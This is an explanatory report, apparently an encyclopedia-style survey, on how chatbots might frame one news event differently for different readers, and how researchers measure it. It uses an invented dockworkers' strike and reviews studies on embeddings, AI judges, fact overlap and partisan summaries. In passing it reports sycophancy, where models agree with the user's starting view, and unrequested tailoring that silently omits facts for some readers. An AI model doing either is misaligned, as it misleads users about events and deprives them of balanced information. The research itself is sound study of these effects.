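# How language models describe the same news event to different audiences: what has been measured and what it means

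## News framing and the ways a chatbot learns who is reading

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini let people converse with such a model. When someone asks a chatbot about a strike or an election, the model writes a new account, and any text it has received about that person can affect which facts it includes, their order and the wording. Two people who ask about the same event on the same afternoon may therefore read different accounts, though some of the difference is chance, since a model seldom produces the same answer twice even for the same person.

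Most people still don't get their news from chatbots, but a growing share do. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Another 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. About half of US adults use chatbots for something, but in an October Pew poll of 5,273 adults, only 8% used them to find out about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

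Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Use is higher in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). It is also above average among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or right (15%), whose politics would give a chatbot the most to tailor to. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, pointed out that the institute found no growth in the US or the UK. Pew did find growth in the US, but it polled later and asked about a looser habit than weekly use. The most common use is asking a follow-up question about the news (42% of those who use chatbots for news), and each follow-up gives the model a little more text from which to infer who the reader is.

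### Frames

The slant and shape of a news account are usually called its frame. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave a definition that researchers still use: to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Salience is how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to the audience. A writer can raise it by placing the information early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

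Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, passed moral judgment on them and presented US support for the other side as the solution. A frame need not include all four of these elements, and many sentences in a news story contain none of them.

Entman held that what a text omits matters as much as what it includes, because readers are unlikely to think of an explanation they never see. He thought that a reporter could follow the rules of objectivity, scatter some opposing facts through a story and still leave one frame dominant. He criticised researchers who simply count the positive and negative statements in a text, since statements in the headline and the last paragraph do not carry equal weight. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced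 anybody. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, similarly distinguished frames in communication, which are properties of what a speaker says, from frames in thought, which are a person's understanding of a situation. A study of chatbot output alone can find only frames in communication.

Druckman also distinguished two kinds of framing. In equivalence framing, two wordings carry logically the same information, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between programmes to fight an imaginary disease that threatened 600 people. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When they said instead that 400 people would die under that programme,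 22% chose it.

Emphasis framing highlights different considerations, each of which may be true and relevant. In Druckman's example, a speaker can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Roughly nine in ten frames tested in political experiments are emphasis frames, according to a review summarised in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025). News outlets routinely use this kind of framing. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Respect for Marriage Act, a US law. Left-leaning outlets covered it as a historic win for gay rights with support from both parties, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on judicial overreach and possible constitutional challenges.

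Equivalence and emphasis are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Brugman noted that a speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy probably favours it, while one who reports that a third oppose it probably does not, so the choice of wording itself conveys information. A single word can do this too. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals. One contrasted the neutral report that shopkeepers "opened their shops again" with the report that they "could open" them, which suggests that something had been stopping them.

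### An invented example: three days at Port Ellery

Port Ellery does not exist, and the following strike is invented. Ten facts make up the full record of it:

1. Dockworkers at Port Ellery went on strike for three days, from Monday to Wednesday.
2. Of the port's 1,600 dockworkers, 1,200 joined the strike.
3. The strike followed an announcement by the port company that it would cut night crews from eight workers to six.
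4. Union leaders say that the smaller crews would make night work dangerous.
5. Company managers say that the port will lose traffic to cheaper rivals unless its costs fall.
6. The company puts the cost of the strike at $18 million.
7. Police arrested 14 strikers on Tuesday for blocking a gate.
8. A truck hit a striker outside the port on Tuesday and broke her leg.
9. The union had turned down a 4% pay rise the week before the strike.
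10. Work resumed on Thursday, after both sides agreed to let a mediator hear the dispute.

Suppose that two people ask a chatbot what happened. One is a warehouse worker who has mentioned that she belongs to a union. She might read this:

> Three-quarters of the dockworkers at Port Ellery walked out for three days this week after the port company announced it would cut night crews from eight workers to six. Union leaders say the smaller crews would make night work dangerous. On Tuesday a truck hit a striker outside the port and broke her leg. Work resumed on Thursday, and a mediator will hear the dispute.

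The other has mentioned that he owns a business importing furniture. His account might run:

> A three-day strike by dockworkers at Port Ellery cost $18 million, according to the port company. The union had turned down a 4% pay rise the week before. Police arrested 14 strikers on Tuesday for blocking a gate. Managers say the port will lose traffic to cheaper rivals unless its costs fall. Work resumed on Thursday, and a mediator will now hear the dispute.

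Every sentence in both accounts is true. Each account contains six of the ten facts, but they share only two, the strike and the return to work. The warehouse worker reads about a safety dispute that the company started. The truck accident had nothing to do with night crews, but mentioning it right after the union's warning makes the warning seem stronger. The importer reads about an expensive dispute over pay and never learns that the company planned to cut crews.

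These differences are almost all matters of emphasis. An equivalence change would be smaller, such as writing "a quarter of the dockworkers kept working" in place of "three-quarters walked out", or $6 million a day in place of $18 million over three days. A third sort of change would be an error, such as dropping "according to the port company" from the cost figure. The company is an interested party, and without the attribution, a true report of its claim would become an assertion that nobody has established.

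### How the audience reaches the model

The only information a language model has about its reader is what its input states or implies. Before each reply, the chatbot's software assembles one long input, which can include the developer's standing instructions, text the user has saved in the settings, notes from past conversations, the current conversation and any web pages found by a search. The model then writes a continuation of that input.

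| Route | Example with the port strike | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Request to write for someone | "Summarise the Port Ellery strike for small importers" | Stated |
| User's statement about themselves | "I'm in a union. What happened at Port Ellery?" | Stated |
| Custom instructions, which the user saves once and the software adds to later conversations | "I own a furniture import business" | Stated, perhaps months earlier |
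| Stored memory, which the software keeps from past conversations | A note that the user once wanted help with a customs form | Usually inferred |
| Earlier turns in the same conversation | A question ten minutes ago about strike pay | Inferred |
| Word choice | "The walkout over safety" or "the port shutdown" | Inferred |
| Language | The same question in Spanish or in English | Inferred |

Word choice is hard to study because it changes both the question and who the reader appears to be. Somebody who asks why the strikers shut the port is asking a different question from somebody who asks why the company cut its crews, so a model that gives them different facts may only be answering what each of them asked. The journalists Yu and colleagues interviewed had run into this problem in their own research. One had found that questions with different framings produced opposing answers, both supported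 by sources from the same outlet. Another observed that models tend to agree with whatever approach the user starts from, which researchers call sycophancy.

The language of a question can change which sources a chatbot reads before it answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about same-day BBC stories in six languages. When the question was in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources reported different details. A Hindi speaker may therefore get different facts without the model tailoring its answer to what Hindi speakers want to hear.

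Users sometimes ask a chatbot to adapt its account of an event, and sometimes it does so without being asked. A user who types "explain the strike to a ten-year-old" has requested tailoring and can judge whether the result fits. The warehouse worker at Port Ellery made no such request and only mentioned her union, perhaps in passing. If the chatbot then leaves the arrests out of the account it gives her, she has no sign that it tailored anything. Custom instructions can be requests or just background. "Keep it short, I read on my phone" is a request for brevity, but it is hard to tell whether a user who writes "I own a furniture import business" wants that to affect an account of a labour dispute. One of the professionals in the study by Yu and colleagues preferred to ask audiences directly what they wanted instead of inferring it.

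The person who prompts the chatbot may also not be the person who reads the result. An editor can have a chatbot turn one report into a version for teenagers and another for pensioners. The editor knows that both versions exist, but the teenager sees only one, without the prompt, and can't easily ask what it leaves out. Newsrooms have always adapted stories. One journalist told Yu and colleagues that she had illustrated a piece on music and recovery from surgery with Taylor Swift for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones. A model can produce many more versions, and a manager at a German broadcaster doubted that journalists could check every line if there were a thousand versions.

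### What most studies hold fixed

Most experiments on how models treat different users vary the user and ask for a view on an issue such as immigration, an opinion of a politician or an answer to a survey item, rather than asking about an event. These questions are convenient because each reply can be placed on a scale, but they test agreement more than description. A model might support dockworkers' right to strike when talking to a union member and oppose it when talking to an importer, but give both the same ten facts about Port Ellery. It might also decline to take sides with either user but leave the truck accident out of one account.

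A direct test would keep the event, source material and question the same, change only the information the model receives about the reader, and repeat each condition often enough to show how much of the variation is chance. Few studies do all of this, and the closest ones tend to lack one part. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models write faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries of the same 1,000 news articles. That design fixes the event, but its prompts name a slant and mention no reader. Kennedy and colleagues (2025) had models write Democratic and Republican articles on general political topics without a source report, so the two versions can't be checked against a common list of facts. Suzgun and colleagues drew the questions for each language from that language's own BBC service, so the Hindi and English questions were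 mostly about different events, and they scored accuracy, not framing.

Yu and colleagues came closest. Alongside their interviews, they had four models each rewrite 12 published articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences: young people who get their news on social media, radio listeners over 65, readers with an intermediate grasp of the language, residents of a small town, and specialists. The versions did not all keep the same essential facts. However, the audiences differed in age, language skill, place and expertise but not in politics, and the prompt explicitly asked for the tailoring.

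## How two accounts of one event are compared

Researchers compare accounts of an event by their meaning, by their tone or political slant, and by the facts they contain. These comparisons can give different results for the same pair of texts. The warehouse worker's and the importer's accounts of the Port Ellery strike share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a measure of meaning would probably rate them as similar, but they have only two facts in common.

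### Similarity of meaning

Most measures of meaning rely on an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers (its embedding). Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list gives the coordinates of an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

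The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, so that only their directions affect the result. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 on top and 5 × 5 = 25 below, a similarity of 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which contain hundreds of numbers.

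Comparing the embeddings of two accounts takes little compute and needs no list of facts. ConsistencyAI, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to different personas, uses this method. But a single score for whole texts mostly reflects their topic and wording, and a missing fact changes it very little. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) deleted sentences from essays, reviews, scientific abstracts and other documents, then compared each result with the original. When they removed half of a text's sentences, all from the middle, the median similarity was still 95%.

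Similarity also depends on where in a text the difference occurs. Cutting half of the sentences from the start lowered the median similarity 10.6% further than cutting them from the end. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that, with a widely used OpenAI embedding model, the opening of a text had a similarity of 0.87 to the whole and the closing part only 0.73. Suppose two accounts of the port strike are identical except that one mentions, in its second-to-last sentence, the company's plan to cut night crews. Their cosine similarity would be very high, although readers of the other account would not learn why the strike began.

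A changed fact can be even harder to detect than a missing one. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) used a language model to produce two versions of each of about 83,000 short texts, one a faithful rewrite in a different style and the other a near-copy with one fact altered, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". On 8,327 test cases, a standard embedding model placed the false copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite 99.58% of the time, with average similarities of 0.9919 and 0.8269. Length explains part of this result, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals and the longest ones scored worst. Even after training designed to correct the problem, the model ranked the faithful version first in only 29.37% of cases. Negation can also have little effect on similarity. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence and its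 negation had a similarity of 0.98, while changing "may" to "may very well" gave 0.96.

A study of tailored news needs a measure that responds more to missing facts than to simpler wording, and cosine similarity does nearly the opposite. An account of the strike that gives a ten-year-old every fact in simple words may score as quite different from the adult version, while an adult version that omits the arrests scores as nearly identical. The same cosine value can also mean different things in different embedding models. Adeola's retrained model gave even the false copies an average of 0.95, so a score of 0.9 is informative only when compared with other scores from the same model.

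### Tone and slant

The simplest way to measure tone is to count words from a list that marks some as positive and others as negative. This method usually ignores word order and grammar. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four Best Practices for Measuring News Sentiment Using 'Off-the-Shelf' Dictionaries*, note that one standard list includes "trump" as a positive word, because the verb means to beat something. Software that converts a text to lower case would then count a president's surname as a positive word. *What's the Tone?* compared five ready-made tools on economic news and found little overlap between them, so a difference in tone measured with one tool may disappear with another.

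Tone is harder to measure in news, because even a neutrally written report of a fatal accident contains many negative words. *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures tone relative to a neutral, expert-written summary of the same event. The method discards every word that also appears in the neutral summary, keeps the remaining words that are strongly pleasant or unpleasant, and adds up scores for how intense those words are. In a test on 50 pairs of summaries, it agreed with the majority of human raters about which summary was more biased in 80% of cases. For the port strike, "rampage" would count as biased, but "arrested" would not, because it appears in the neutral record. Since the method counts only words that a writer adds, it cannot detect when an account omits the arrests.

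Sentiment classifiers, trained models that label a text as positive, negative or neutral, take account of grammar but have their own biases. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven language models how each sentence portrayed the person. All seven gave some sentences different labels when only the name changed, and they tended to rate sentences about far-right politicians more negatively. Replacing real names with invented ones reduced the problem but did not remove it. If a chatbot's account for one reader names a left-wing senator and its account for another names a right-wing one, a classifier may rate their tone differently only because of the names.

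Tone is also different from stance, the position a text takes towards something. A text can be positive in tone and still oppose its target, as *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) explains. An account that praises the courage of the Port Ellery strikers would score as positive, but it does not favour the port company.

Most recent studies measure slant with an AI judge, a language model that scores a text on a scale such as −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). Judges tend to agree with one another. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges gave the same label to 93.9% of answers, and their scores correlated at 0.923. But both judges were also among the six systems being tested, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

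Comparisons with people are more mixed. On 200 responses in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), AI judges were about as consistent as human raters: the judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.79, and the humans' at 0.77. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three judges correlated with the average human rating at only 0.626, but this was a hard test because its 100 responses came from the condition in which the judges agreed least. Difficulty also mattered in *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the half of its sample drawn at random, a Claude judge reached a kappa of 0.69 with human annotators, who reached 0.81 with each other. On the full sample of 50 pairs, which included harder cases, Claude's kappa was 0.25 below the human figure and another judge's was 0.42 below.

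Part of the difficulty is that political lean is hard to score, even for experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts agreed with each other on lean at only 0.65 on a similar chance-corrected scale. The AI judge matched the experts' settled verdicts fairly well on lean (0.79 out of 1, on a score that counts both false alarms and misses) and better on neutrality (0.86).

An AI judge's zero point is also unreliable. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges a left-leaning text, a right-leaning text and a balanced one. The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5, where positive numbers mean left. A score of +15 is therefore weak evidence that an account leans left. The gap between two accounts is more reliable because a constant error cancels out. Scores of +25 and +5 are 20 points apart wherever the true centre lies. In *Poli-Bias*, the two judges used the scale differently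 but supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons between conditions. AI judges can therefore show that a model's slant differs between readers more reliably than they can show whether its default account is neutral.

### Facts

A factual comparison begins by splitting the event into single claims that can each be true or false, as in the ten-point record of the port strike. Each claim should keep its source, because a list that records the $18 million without naming the company will miss a lost attribution. Fact coverage is the share of the list that an account includes. Overlap compares two accounts directly and is usually the Jaccard index, which Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, used to compare search results:

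$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{facts in both accounts}}{\text{facts in at least one account}}$$

In the original example, the worker's and the importer's accounts each covered six of the ten facts, so each had a coverage of 0.6. They shared only two of the ten, so their overlap was 0.2. Judged by coverage alone, the two readers would seem equally well informed, even though four of the six facts each one learned were missing from the other's account.

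Researchers need results for each fact as well as the total, as a study of health advice shows. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about quitting smoking on behalf of 12 personas, five times each, and checked every answer for seven facts. GPT-5.5 gave teenage personas an average of 4.40 facts and 40-year-olds 5.08, but it named prescription medication in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. US health authorities do not recommend those drugs for minors, so the omission may be right. A news study that reported only the total could likewise miss that one group of readers is rarely told about the arrests. The total also gives all ten facts about the port strike equal weight, although the plan to cut crews, unlike the number of workers who joined, explains why the strike happened.

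Yousefi and colleagues found the facts by searching for set terms, which takes little effort and is repeatable but can miss a fact in unfamiliar wording. The size of this error depends heavily on the text. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) checked whether explanations of medical predictions correctly stated which factors raised a patient's risk and which lowered it. A rule-based search gave one system's very short explanations a score of 0.075 out of 1, while a language model gave the same texts 0.999. A researcher using only the rule-based search would have concluded that the explanations were nearly always wrong or incomplete.

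Two accounts can also contradict each other. If one reports 1,200 strikers and the other 900, at least one is false, whereas two accounts that omit different facts can both be true. It makes sense to count contradictions separately from omissions, since either could cause low overlap.

Two accounts can also differ in how confidently they state the same facts, which a list of facts may hide. "Police arrested 14 strikers" and "police reportedly arrested 14 strikers" would normally count as the same fact. Yousefi and colleagues measured confidence by counting how many of 20 hedging or deferring phrases appeared in each answer. A count like this does not show which claim a phrase applies to or whether the doubt is justified. Accurate news reporting often requires phrases such as "according to the company", so fewer hedges do not make an account better.

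### The repeat baseline

The original pair of port-strike accounts exaggerated the differences for clarity. Suppose instead that the worker and the importer get the answers below, and that the worker asks the same question again in a new conversation. The numbers refer to the ten facts in the record.

| Answer | Facts included | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, first answer | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 0.8 |
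| Importer | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 0.7 |
| Worker, second answer | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 0.8 |

The chatbot's first answer to the worker and its answer to the importer share six of the nine facts that appear in either, an overlap of 6/9 = 0.67. Its two answers to the worker share seven of nine, an overlap of 7/9 = 0.78, so answers can differ by 0.22 through chance alone. The answers to the two readers differ by 0.33, and only the remaining 0.11 can be attributed to the audience.

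In their study of search engines, Hannák and colleagues included in each experiment a control account set up identically to one of the test accounts. Any difference between the two accounts' results was noise. They also had 200 people run searches on their own Google accounts and compared the results with those of fresh accounts. After subtracting the noise, they found that personalisation had changed 11.7% of results on average. A later Princeton audit of people's own ChatGPT accounts also used a repeat baseline.

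The baseline has to use the same measure as the main comparison. When Hannák and colleagues compared the results shown to two identical user accounts, the lists overlapped almost perfectly (0.998), but their order varied more (a rank correlation of 0.88). A chatbot might similarly give the same facts every time but lead with a different one. A researcher who wanted to show that the importer reads about the cost first would also need to know how often the worker does.

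The repeated questions must also be independent of each other. One Google search could affect the results of the next for about ten minutes, so the researchers waited eleven minutes between searches. With a chatbot, stored memory or an unfinished conversation can put the first answer into the input for the second, which would make the two more alike than independent answers would be. Asking the second question a day later can make the answers differ more, because a chatbot that searches the web may by then find new reports about the event.

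One repeat is not enough to establish the baseline. If the worker's second answer had also contained eight facts but shared only six with the first, the overlap would have been 6/10 = 0.60. The baseline would then have been lower than the overlap between the two readers, and the audience would have appeared to make no difference. With 20 answers for each reader, a researcher can average over 400 pairs of answers to different readers and, for each reader, 190 pairs of answers to that same reader. The baseline should include the importer's pairs as well as the worker's, since his answers might vary more than hers.

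Whether models' answers vary more between versions of a prompt or between repeat runs of the same version depends on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Repeat runs accounted for 33.70% of the variation in how many ideas the models gave, and the version of the prompt for 4.22%. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt accounted for 36.43% and repeat runs for 10.56%. This was a creative task, and answers about a documented event may vary less.

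A study that holds one news event fixed needs repeated runs, because it cannot reduce random variation by averaging over many events. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 different cues about a user's background and found that the variation between runs was 5 to 18 times smaller than the spread between cues. But each figure was an average over 150 prompts, which reduces random variation roughly twelvefold. For a single answer, the random variation would have been about as large as the effect of the cues.

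### Frames that a fact check does not catch

Even a perfect comparison of facts would miss much of what Entman meant by framing. Three recent papers tried to measure what is left.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2026), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied how often language models introduce a frame when they summarise news. They collected 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and other large models of its period. For one article, a human-written summary said a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model's summary described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals".

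A jury of three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not framed, by majority vote. An expert in framing analysis then labelled a random 320 of them, consulting a second expert on doubtful cases, and reached a kappa of 0.616 with the jury. Of the summaries the jury had called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8%. Of those it had called not framed, the experts considered 16.3% framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the jury's results. If *p* is the share of a system's summaries that the jury labelled as framed, the calibrated rate is

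$$0.778\,p+0.163\,(1-p)$$

If half of a system's summaries are labelled as framed, its corrected rate is 47%. No system can score below 16.3% or above 77.8%, so the correction also narrows the differences between systems.

Human writers framed about 53% of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the large models exceeded that rate. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, which many large models also exceeded. Small models often framed less than the human writers did, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a clear frame. Models given extra training on this set of BBC articles and summaries framed 8 to 19 percentage points less often than the same models without it.

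The calibration applies one pair of error rates to all 27 systems. If the jury was more likely to label fluent prose as framed, the framing rates for large models are too high. The yes-or-no label is a bigger limitation for comparing audiences. The worker's and the importer's accounts of the port strike would both count as framed, so the label would not show that the model had framed the strike in opposite ways for the two readers.

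Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, separated facts from framing by holding the facts constant. Liu listed six to ten facts from each of 60 news articles, then had a language model rewrite every article in nine ways that preserved those facts. The model used more favourable or unfavourable words, changed the grammatical subject of sentences, or moved information up or down the article. It applied each technique at three strengths, with every edit recorded. Liu then asked models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families to identify how each of the 540 rewrites was framed and to write a neutral version, without seeing the original.

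All three models kept the facts reasonably well, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but they reversed only 4.4% to 6.8% of the recorded edits. They correctly identified both the technique and its direction in 18.9% of cases, and even in those cases they reversed only 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1%). Changes to the order of information were the hardest to undo, with reversal rates between 1.2% and 3.8%. Kimi was the best at recognising framing, but it also reported framing in 75% of the unaltered articles.

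Those reversal rates probably make the models look worse than they were. An article can be neutral in many ways, and a rewrite with a different neutral order from the original would have earned no credit. Liu also did not test how well a human editor would do, or whether readers still found the rewrites slanted. The factual score stayed between 0.83 and 0.84 whichever technique was used to frame the article, and this result matters most for comparing accounts. Two accounts of the port strike that each contained all ten facts would have an overlap of 1.0, even if one began with the striker's broken leg and the other with the $18 million.

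Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, studied changes in who appears responsible for an event. They had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic turn about 2,000 news articles into summaries and into short stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator, a neighbour or a journalist. Models from the other two companies then judged each text for six kinds of distortion. They also judged whether the narrator's point of view justified each change, and the rates below exclude justified changes. The examples apply the six kinds to the port strike.

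| Distortion | Invented example | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing actor | "Night crews shrank", with no mention of the company | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Causal fading | The crew cuts and the strike both appear, but not as cause and effect | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Role reversal | The striker injures the truck driver | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claim laundering | "The strike cost $18 million", with no mention of who says so | 44.9% | 34.0% |
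| Selective omission | The plan to cut crews is missing | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented addition | Strikers throw stones at the police | 41.7% | 54.6% |

Lost attribution, omissions and additions were common in both summaries and stories. Distortions of responsibility (vanishing actor, causal fading and role reversal) were rare in summaries and several times more common in stories. When a distortion concerned a perpetrator and had a clear direction, it reduced the perpetrator's responsibility in 67.4% of cases. Counting passive verbs would not have revealed this, because the stories used about half as many as the articles. In one story, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The verb is active, but its subject is the conversation rather than the accused man.

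Checking each claim against the source did not reveal distortions of responsibility. Of 1,445 stories about events such as crimes, disasters and attacks, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the original article, but at least one judge found a distortion of responsibility in 34.0% of those 562. Both judges found one in only 27 (about 5%), so the measured rate depends greatly on how strict the judge is.

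People had trouble with these judgments too. The three researchers independently relabelled 50 cases on which the AI judges had disagreed. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.38 when the dispute was over whether a distortion had occurred, and −0.07, slightly worse than chance, when it was over whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change. The rates themselves may not carry over to accounts for different readers, because telling a story as a victim is different from writing a report for one. But anyone who scores tailored news will still have to judge which changes the audience justifies.

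### Guessing the reader from the text

All of these measures require a researcher to decide in advance what kind of difference to look for, but a re-identification test does not. The researcher removes any label that identifies a text's intended audience, then asks a judge to guess the audience. If the judge does better than chance over many texts, the versions must differ in some consistent way.

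Musicco and colleagues ran this test on XstrAI, a system that explains predictions about diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. For each case, the system wrote an explanation for each audience from the same record, which contained the prediction and how much factors such as age and body mass index had contributed to it. The researchers removed marks that identified the system, shuffled the three texts and asked a model to match each with its audience. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each matched all three texts correctly in all 208 cases. On average, random guessing would match a third of the texts correctly, and all three in one case out of six.

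A perfect score shows that XstrAI's versions differed reliably, but not how much or in what respect. The texts kept their technical vocabulary, including the name of the statistical method behind the predictions, and the judges might have recognised the version for data scientists from that alone. The judges also knew that each set contained one text per audience, so if they recognised two, they could infer the third. Musicco and colleagues themselves suggested that the task may have been easy for such capable models.

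The study's other measurements show that the content did change. The explanations for patients left out the patients' own test values and moved factors a patient could act on, such as body mass index, up the order by an average of 0.62 places. But the judges might also have scored 100% if the three versions had differed only in jargon.

A low score would be just as hard to interpret, because it depends on the method used to identify the audience. Musicco and colleagues also classified the texts by comparing each sentence's embedding with those of real writing by or for each audience. This method identified the correct audience for 89% of the stroke explanations and 83% of the diabetes ones, but for only 56% of the diabetes explanations meant for data scientists. A researcher who used only this method would have underestimated how recognisable those texts were.

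XstrAI had instructions to tailor its explanations, but the same test could also be used to check for unrequested tailoring. A judge would read many accounts of the Port Ellery strike and guess whether each had gone to the union member or the business owner. Chance variation affects both readers' accounts alike and would not help the judge, so a score reliably above 50% would be evidence of tailoring. The researcher could then have the judge guess again from only a list of the facts in each account, to find out whether the facts differed.

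## Experiments that ask for an account written for a named audience

Researchers can test whether a model can adapt a news account by giving it an article and asking for a version written for a named audience. The event and the source text stay fixed, so any difference between versions comes from the request or from chance. These experiments measure what a model can do when instructed, so they don't show whether it tailors news unasked.

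In most of these experiments, researchers ask the model to write from a point of view rather than for a particular reader. An editor who asks for a report on the Port Ellery strike from the union's point of view wants the model to take a side, but one who asks for a report for union members may want it to be impartial, because members who have to vote on a mediator's proposal need to understand the company's position as well as their own. A request can also combine a point of view with readers who reject it, as when a union wants a leaflet that will win over importers.

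Few experiments have asked models to write for particular readers. The five audiences that Yu and colleagues used for their 12 rewritten articles did not differ in politics. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) came closer to using a political audience. It had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, rephrase ten articles to lower their emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style". The model had to keep the facts and any criticism, since the aim was to reduce the bias that conservative readers saw in the articles, not to argue a conservative case. But the prompt also allowed passive constructions wherever they might reduce perceived bias, and these can hide who was responsible for an event.

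### Democratic, Republican and default summaries

In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) ran a large early experiment on which political side a model's default account resembles, a question that later work still faces. They collected 20,344 news articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, gun control, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, now several generations old (LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and PaLM 2), summarised every article three times, once in line with Democratic views, once in line with Republican views and once with no political instruction. The researchers described the partisan summaries as "catering to a specific audience", but their prompts specified a viewpoint and no reader.

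They compared how often each word appeared in the Republican and Democratic summaries to find the words most typical of each. On immigration, the most typically Democratic words included "comprehensive" and "reform", and the most typically Republican ones included "security" and "fence". On LGBTQ+ rights, "community" was typically Democratic, while "religious" and "traditional" were typically Republican. The summaries differ in theme as well as vocabulary, since a summary about reform and a summary about a fence present immigration as different problems. Word counts give only a rough picture, though, because the Republican list for gun control included "find" and "news", which have no obvious political meaning.

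The models' lists of the 20 most partisan words for each party partly overlapped. Averaged over pairs of different models, the overlap was 40.5% for Democratic words and 36.65% for Republican ones. The paper's headline figures of 55% and 52% are higher because they also count each model's 100% overlap with itself.

To locate the default summaries, Vijay and colleagues trained one classifier to tell them from the Democratic versions and another to tell them from the Republican ones. The harder two sets of texts are to tell apart, the more alike they are. The researchers' index is the difference between the two classifiers' accuracies:

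$$P = A_{\text{Democratic}} - A_{\text{Republican}}$$

A negative value means the default summaries were closer to the Democratic versions. The value was negative in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic, with an average of −2.83 percentage points. The largest gap was −9.49, for PaLM 2 on gun control, while Vicuna's average was almost zero (−0.04).

The gap's consistent direction is more impressive than its size. On average, the classifiers told a model's default summaries from its Democratic ones with 55.45% accuracy and from its Republican ones with 57.99%, compared with 50% for guessing. All three versions were therefore hard to tell apart, so the index compares two weak signals.

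The result could also have causes other than a lean in the models. Vijay and colleagues found their articles by topic through Google News, which does not guarantee an even mix of left- and right-leaning outlets, and a faithful summary of a left-leaning article would naturally resemble the Democratic version. The models may also have changed their style more when asked to write as Republicans than as Democrats.

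### How well models write with a slant

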